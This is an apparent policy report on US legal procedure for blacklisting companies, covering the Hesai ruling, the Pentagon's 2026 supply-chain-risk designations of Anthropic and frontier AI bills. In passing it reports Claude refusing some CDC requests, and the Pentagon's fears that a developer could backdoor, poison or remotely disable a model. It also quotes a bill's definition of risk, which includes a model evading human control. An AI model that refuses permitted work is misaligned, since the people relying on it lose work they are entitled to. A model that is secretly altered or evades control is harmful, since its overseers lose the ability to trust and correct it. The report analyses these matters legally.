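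The Pentagon argued that it did not have to give advance notice because the list protects national security. The D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar argument in 2001, and it again required a "particularized" showing that earlier notice would cause harm in this case.

The one harm the Pentagon suggested was that a company warned of a listing might hide its ties to the Chinese government by moving assets or concealing who owned it. But it did not explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company, would do this. Hesai had also been on the list since January, so a warning in October would have given it no obvious new reason to hide anything. The court contrasted Hesai's situation with a 1974 case in which officials had seized a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. A California court relied on the Hesai ruling nine days later in a case brought by Anthropic.

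Last, the government argued that Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. The court did not require such evidence, because Hesai had been unable to answer the new material before the decision and the judges would not assume that its answer would have made no difference. This standard is much easier for a company to meet than the harmless-error test under which the Al Haramain charity lost.

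The court ruled only on procedure, so it did not decide whether Friedman had interpreted the statute correctly. It left the 2024 listing in force, noting that the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026. The new listing arguably weakened the security case for keeping the old one, but it also meant that cancelling the old one would achieve less.

### Relisting on a better record

After its defeats in 2021, the government dropped the Xiaomi and Luokung listings. It has since tended to replace a contested listing with a new one. In June 2026, it gave new reasons for listing DJI, such as that the Chinese government had selected the company as a "Single Champion". In 2024, Congress had made that title a ground for listing.

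A new listing does not necessarily end a lawsuit over the old one. The D.C. Circuit allowed both appeals to continue because each year's list might separately damage a company's reputation, and because the Pentagon might repeat the same mistakes. The court noted that the Pentagon might already have denied Hesai a hearing again in June 2026. A company still has to contest any new reasons for listing it, though, and winning against an old listing does not remove the company from the current list.

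The Pentagon removed WuXi in November 2026, three months after the injunction. The removal was "without prejudice to relisting", according to the official notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Boasberg had also said the Pentagon could list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the statutory test.

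Relisting can make a list more accurate if the authority reconsiders the evidence. After the Hesai ruling, the authority should send a company the unclassified part of the case against it before relisting it. This would take some work in a year with 65 additions, but the Pentagon already writes internal reports to support its listings and could send those.

It is unclear whether the government has sought further review in Hesai's case, and press accounts mention no such request. The usual deadlines were 2 October to ask the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing and 16 November to petition the Supreme Court, which can extend its deadline by up to sixty days.

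Other companies are still challenging the list. Alibaba won an injunction in October 2026, but *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) described an order about access to Pentagon contracts under the lobbying rule, not Alibaba's own listing. The memory-chip maker CXMT sued in August. A lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) said its case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to label a company as linked to the military.

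## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon used two other statutes to designate Anthropic, the American AI developer that makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" to national security. A California judge cancelled one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to allow two of them, and the Pentagon concluded that it could not rely on Anthropic as a supplier. Neither designation depended on a finding that Claude endangered the public, so the rulings offer little guidance on how to prove that a model is dangerous. They are more useful on procedure, because both courts had to decide whether the government could blacklist an AI company first and hear its answer afterwards.

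### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than its ordinary customers, for example by permitting offensive cyber operations. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude might select and strike a target by itself.

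In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

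Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, saying he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

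In a social media post the next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and added, "This decision is final."

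The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo on Monday 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, Michael wrote that they were "very close here". Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it received the determination itself on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

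### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the military, and section 4713 of title 41, which covers federal agencies generally. Judge Gregory Katsas explained section 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

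| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces | Information technology that agencies buy |
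| Notice to the supplier before the decision | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Required | Required |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Section 3252 requires internal checks instead of a hearing. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, make a written determination and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The California judge suggested that Congress probably left out a hearing because it expected the targets to be hostile foreigners without due process rights.

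Section 4713 gives the supplier a right to be heard, and its urgency exception only postpones that right. An agency head who finds that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action may delay the notice. The agency must then notify the supplier and let it respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency.

Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March. Neither court's rulings bind the other, so the two courts could reach opposite conclusions about the same week of events.

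### The March injunction and the April stay order

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended the President's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation too, but the court refused on 8 April.

The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the California court that the full blacklist could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but the judges gave even a large financial loss little weight compared with the war.

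The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The court sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

### Punishment for speech

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She ruled without a trial because the parties did not dispute the facts that mattered.

The leading claim was retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

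Hegseth had supplied much of the evidence of motive himself by accusing Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under similar restrictions for two years without recording any concern about its supply chain.

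The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin thought the government undermined this argument by also telling her that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation, and the refusal could not fully explain it.

The breadth of the measures also counted against the government. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity covered private business unrelated to the military. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department described a much narrower designation in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Government lawyers conceded that no statute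 authorised Hegseth's wider ban. Lin struck it down anyway because Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly giving contracts to other companies.

An authority that designates AI models could face the same claim, since leading developers often argue publicly about AI regulation. Its best defence would be records showing that it identified the danger before the developer criticised the authority. The Pentagon's only document of that kind was a vendor's report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the alleged risks.

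### A technical mistake that a hearing could have corrected

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two of its executives, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The installed model does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot send a small update either, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it.

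The government soon stopped relying on Michael's claim in court. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later discussed only the danger from new versions of the model. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Lin applied the *Mathews* test and concluded that this mistake showed why the Constitution required a hearing before the designation. The alleged access was the main risk in the only analysis behind the designation, and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake by explaining how the Pentagon runs Claude. But the Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to answer the allegations before acting, and the company learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

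The government also did not show that it had needed to act so quickly. The Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions, so it could have avoided any danger from a future model by delaying installation while the company replied. Secrecy was not a reason to deny the company a reply either, because the government had filed the entire administrative record on the court's public docket.

A hearing might not have changed Hegseth's mind, because he had already called his decision final. The government could still have argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, but it would have had to explain why the Pentagon's own tests could not detect such tampering. The administrative record did not address those tests.

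An authority that designates dangerous models could make a similar mistake. The risk from a model depends partly on who can change it, who monitors its use and whether the developer can withdraw it. The authority can usually get this information from the developer, but not from laboratory tests. Disagreements about a model's abilities will be harder to settle, because experts may interpret the same test results differently.

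### Missing steps and a decision made in advance

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read it as covering hidden attacks by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so only the Pentagon's loss of trust distinguished Anthropic. She reasoned that if that were enough, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

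The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law required. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress left out the required discussion. Michael wrote the risk assessment although he was not the under secretary for intelligence. He was also still negotiating the contract, which gave him an interest in pressuring Anthropic.

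The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Lin disagreed, because fuller information might have changed the decision. That test was far more favorable to the company than the one the Ninth Circuit had applied to the Al Haramain charity.

Lin also found signs of pretext, that is, signs that the government's stated reason was not its real one. Hegseth had announced the result before anyone wrote the analysis, and Michael produced the memo on the next working day. Two days after finding that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael sent a hopeful email about a contract, which was hard to reconcile with that finding. So was Hegseth's threat to compel the company to supply Claude. The government had also changed its account of the risk during the lawsuit. Judges rarely question whether an agency's stated reasons are genuine, but Lin relied on a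 2019 Supreme Court ruling that they must be.

Lin vacated the designation, having found that the Pentagon misapplied the statute itself. In the terrorism cases and *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit had left designations in force because it found only procedural errors. Lin's ruling still lets the Pentagon use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

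### The government's case

The government argues that during an operation, the military must know that its tools will perform every lawful task it gives them. In its view, a supplier that forbids certain uses has what Michael called an "operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its restrictions.

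The Pentagon feared that a company with objections as strong as Anthropic's might act on them by altering a future version of Claude. Large AI models are hard to inspect, so the Pentagon's tests might miss the change. The Pentagon thought two incidents showed that this danger was real. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Later, while speaking to a software contractor, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

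The government argued that refusing to buy from Anthropic would not fully solve this problem, because other contractors could still build Claude into products for the Pentagon. It also asked the courts to defer to its expertise in predicting supply chain risks. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Thayer, a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in the D.C. Circuit.

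This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage. The health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the military operation. The company had also stated its two restrictions openly, so the Pentagon could plan to use other systems for the restricted tasks.

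### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude presented a risk of the kind the statute covers.

Katsas emphasised the limits Anthropic builds into Claude rather than the remote access Michael had alleged. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and has blocked it from helping to make weapons, such as biological weapons. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had then left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

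This reasoning fits the wording of section 4713 better than section 3252. A developer that trains a model to refuse a task could be said to "manipulate" the model's design to "deny" its use, even if the developer means no harm. Anthropic objected that the majority's rule gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

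Frazier (2026) criticised the court in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for taking key parts of its reading from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Another objection is that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the definition, and judges often read a general word at the end of such a list as covering only similar conduct.

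The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes this complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of uncertainty for contractors. An agency would still have to find that excluding a supplier was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. But these requirements will constrain agencies very little if courts accept the findings without much explanation.

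Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified" the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair opportunity to object. If Anthropic learned those reasons only from the determination it received on 19 March, Katsas accepted a delay of about two weeks as prompt.

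Section 4713 allows notice after the decision only under its urgency exception. The best argument for urgency was the military conflict that the judges had mentioned in April. But the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Anthropic pointed out that requiring it to keep supplying Claude contradicted banning other contractors from using it. The delay does not prove that there was no emergency, because a gradual removal may be safer than a sudden one. However, Hegseth had threatened the designation a week before he made it, which left time to send Anthropic the allegations and ask for a quick reply.

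Judge Karen Henderson dissented, probably arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it "did fall within" the definition, but that was the position of the majority, which ruled for the Pentagon, so the summary has probably left out the word "not".

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts ruled differently largely because they applied different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might subvert a national security system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether "any person" might manipulate a product. A supplier can be unreliable without being an enemy, so both courts could have read their statutes correctly. Deference should not have affected those readings, because *Loper Bright* requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

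The scope of each case also mattered for the retaliation claim. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by military contractors, which are hard to explain as a response to one contract term. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is closer to an ordinary purchasing decision. Even so, Hegseth ordered the designation in the same angry post, and the courts drew opposite conclusions about his motive.

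The two courts considered much of the same evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the reasons before the D.C. Circuit also came largely from an under secretary's memo. The courts differed mainly over what the incidents showed. Lin regarded Claude's refusals at the health agency as a fault that Anthropic had corrected, while Katsas took refusals of government requests as evidence that Claude might fail when the military needed it.

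Deference probably mattered most to whether the Pentagon could have done something less drastic, a question on which both statutes require a finding. Lin refused to accept a bare statement that no alternative was available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The majority still upheld the exclusion. Lin said that Anthropic would win even with "maximum deference", because the Pentagon had given no concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

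### How the ruling fits with Hesai

The September ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided only five weeks earlier. *Hesai* required the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to answer before a listing, unless it could justify providing them later. Lin relied on *Hesai* and saw no principled difference between the Chinese military list and a section 3252 designation.

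The cases may differ because Congress expressly allowed delayed notice in section 4713 but not in the statute behind the Chinese military list. But a statute cannot override the Constitution, so the Pentagon would still need a good reason for the delay. The military conflict was a more specific reason than the one it gave in *Hesai*, that a company might hide its ties to China.

Anthropic had also known for months that the Pentagon objected to its terms. That is a weaker distinction, because a company can know about a contract dispute without knowing that officials suspect it of planning to disable its product, as Michael's error about remote access shows.

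One panel of the D.C. Circuit cannot overrule another, so *Hesai* remains binding. An authority that wanted to designate an AI model without notice could cite the September ruling only if it faced a similar emergency. Its case would be stronger if its statute had a similar exception. A plan to impose audits or reporting duties would rarely be urgent enough to justify skipping notice.

### The challenges still open in December 2026

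On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions and that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to hear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch. No decision had been reported by early December.

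In California, the government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would need to appeal the judgment itself. It had sixty days to do so, and it is unclear whether it did.

While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It cannot use the section 3252 designation or stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Other federal agencies cannot lawfully rely on Trump's order as grounds for refusing to use Claude.

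## US frontier AI laws and proposals, 2025 to 2026: general thresholds or individual findings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under procurement statutes that Congress had not written for AI models. California and New York passed laws for the most advanced, or "frontier", models. These laws apply to every developer above certain levels of computation and revenue, and neither state designates anyone. The main federal proposals of 2026 would let the government stop a particular model after finding it dangerous.

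### How California and New York identify developers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

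New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the original text identified developers by the cost of their computation, and that the amendments replaced this with a $500 million revenue test. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law closely follows California's.

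No official has to find a model dangerous before these duties apply, and under *Bi-Metallic* the states do not owe each developer a hearing first. If a state sues a company for a penalty, the company can still argue that the law does not cover it.

California's legislature kept control of the definitions. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but it cannot make them itself. New York gave more power to its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A general power to make rules does not ordinarily let an agency replace a number set by statute, so a new computation threshold would probably need a legislative amendment in New York too.

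No federal statute had displaced either law by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. But a President cannot repeal a state law by order. Federal law could preempt, or override, a state law only through an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law.

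### Amodei's proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, gives an "early outline" of federal legislation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers should slow down enough to make development safe.

The plan summarised in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These duties could apply to all of these companies without a finding about any one model.

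Other parts of the plan do depend on such findings. The government or licensed testers could block a model's release, or even its training inside the company. Developers could not train or deploy a model that passed certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. They would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

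Applying the waiting period requires somebody to decide whether the new model is significantly more capable than the last, even though the provision looks like a general rule. The developer could apply the test itself if the law specified a benchmark score, but if a regulator made the judgement, the developer would have good reason to ask for the evidence and a chance to reply. MetLife waited more than a year for its ruling. On that timetable, a mistaken 60-day wait would end long before the court decided, so any lawsuit would have to move much faster.

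### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It combines general thresholds with individual findings. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer's duties increase with its size:

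- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety work continuously.

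The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying coverage to investment lets smaller companies avoid unnecessary regulation.

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a particular model, including its development and internal use. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

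Each order must explain its basis and state what the developer has to do to end it. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The developer can then sue in the federal trial court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The summary does not name a standard of proof. If the final statute did not name one either, the court would normally apply the deferential tests of the Administrative Procedure Act.

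The definition of an imminent risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could lead to disputes. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. An imminent risk is one that is "present or impending". The Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable risk already presents a "present" one, even if no disaster is near. A developer would answer that "imminent" must require more than a foreseeable risk. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide without deferring to the Secretary.

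The emergency power covers only models above the computation threshold, so the Secretary could not use it against a specialised biology model trained with less computation, however dangerous tests showed it to be. In the EU, the Commission can try to designate a model below the EU threshold if the model is general-purpose.

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so other agencies could not ban a model for that reason with less procedure. Section 8 probably would not have prevented the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, which were based on its reliability as a supplier, not on catastrophic risk.

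The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

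### Anthropic's draft bill: a court decides first

Anthropic had privately offered Congress a different procedure before Amodei's essay appeared. Politico obtained the draft in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would examine each covered developer and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which could block it for 45 days (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026).

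| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on a similar scale |
| When the developer can answer | Usually before a provisional order, and at an expedited hearing | In the court case |
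| Weight of the government's view | The Secretary must justify the order at the hearing | The court decides "without deference" |
| Length of an order | 45 days, or 90 for a final order, renewable after a new finding | 45 days |

Federal law ordinarily allows an immediate appeal of a court order that blocks a company's conduct, so either side could probably appeal.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft would make it very hard to stop a dangerous model because the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That omission would tilt the decision against an order even when the evidence was evenly balanced.

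The evaluators were another weakness. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, evaluators would need a licence, and could lose it if a model they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. They might therefore exaggerate a danger to protect themselves.

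Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's preemption clause was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

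### Regulatory capture and retaliation

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by burdening their smaller rivals. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft. He thought the threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

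He is right that more companies will cross a fixed computation threshold as chips become cheaper, but the draft also had a $500 million revenue test, which would exclude most startups. Lawfare reports that startups doubt such exemptions spare them compliance costs, though it would help to know which costs they mean.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Anthropic's proposals better than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leading developer first and give its rivals time to catch up, but letting developers choose and pay lightly regulated evaluators would benefit the companies being evaluated. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an earlier response to Amodei, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

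Others worry that the government would use a blocking power to punish companies it dislikes. The California ruling that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic supports this concern. Hashim thought the October draft was the work of a company protecting itself from "a capricious executive branch". He quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

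Requiring the government to go to court is a reasonable protection against this, and it need not be slow. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, in some emergencies without first hearing the other side. Congress could adopt this requirement without the October draft's one-sided test for harm.

### Which approach is easier to defend in court

Under a computation threshold, a developer can challenge little about its own case except the measurement, but it can still challenge the law as a whole. It might argue that a duty to publish safety plans compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked, on similar grounds, parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies. If such a challenge to SB 53 succeeded, it could remove a duty for every developer.

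Thresholds also become less accurate over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, so a law with a 10²⁶ threshold would not cover a new model with that capability. As computing gets cheaper, the law would also cover more developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

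The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years, but Commerce could only raise them. Raising them would exclude models that had become harmless by comparison. Congress would have to act to cover dangerous models that fell below the thresholds.

An individual finding can consider what a model does and how its developer protects it. It also gives the developer more to challenge, including the tests, the reasoning, the hearing and the official's motive. A developer has a strong reason to sue when an order stops a valuable product, and under the FRONTIER Act it would risk a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day if it ignored the order. A 90-day order might expire before an appeal ended, although courts can sometimes still decide the case if the dispute is likely to recur.

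A threshold's errors seem tolerable for routine duties such as publishing a safety plan, because wrongly including a large developer does it little harm. But few models will warrant a ban, and stopping the wrong one would do enough harm to justify the expense of an individual finding. The FRONTIER Act's basic division is therefore sensible, though its emergency power should not depend on the same computation threshold as its reporting duties.

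### Who should make the finding

The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce and the rulemaking power to an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints. A cabinet officer can act quickly, and the President answers politically for the result, but the officer may also be negotiating with the developer or defending the administration against the developer's criticism.

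A technical institute would understand the evidence better, and the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A June 2026 draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would write CAISI into law and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI's scientists might therefore lack independence, despite their expertise.

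OpenAI proposed that CAISI test every frontier model before release but have no power to block one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the test would mean little unless CAISI had enough staff. It also thought government testing might be faster than creating a private market of assessors, since there were only about five frontier developers.

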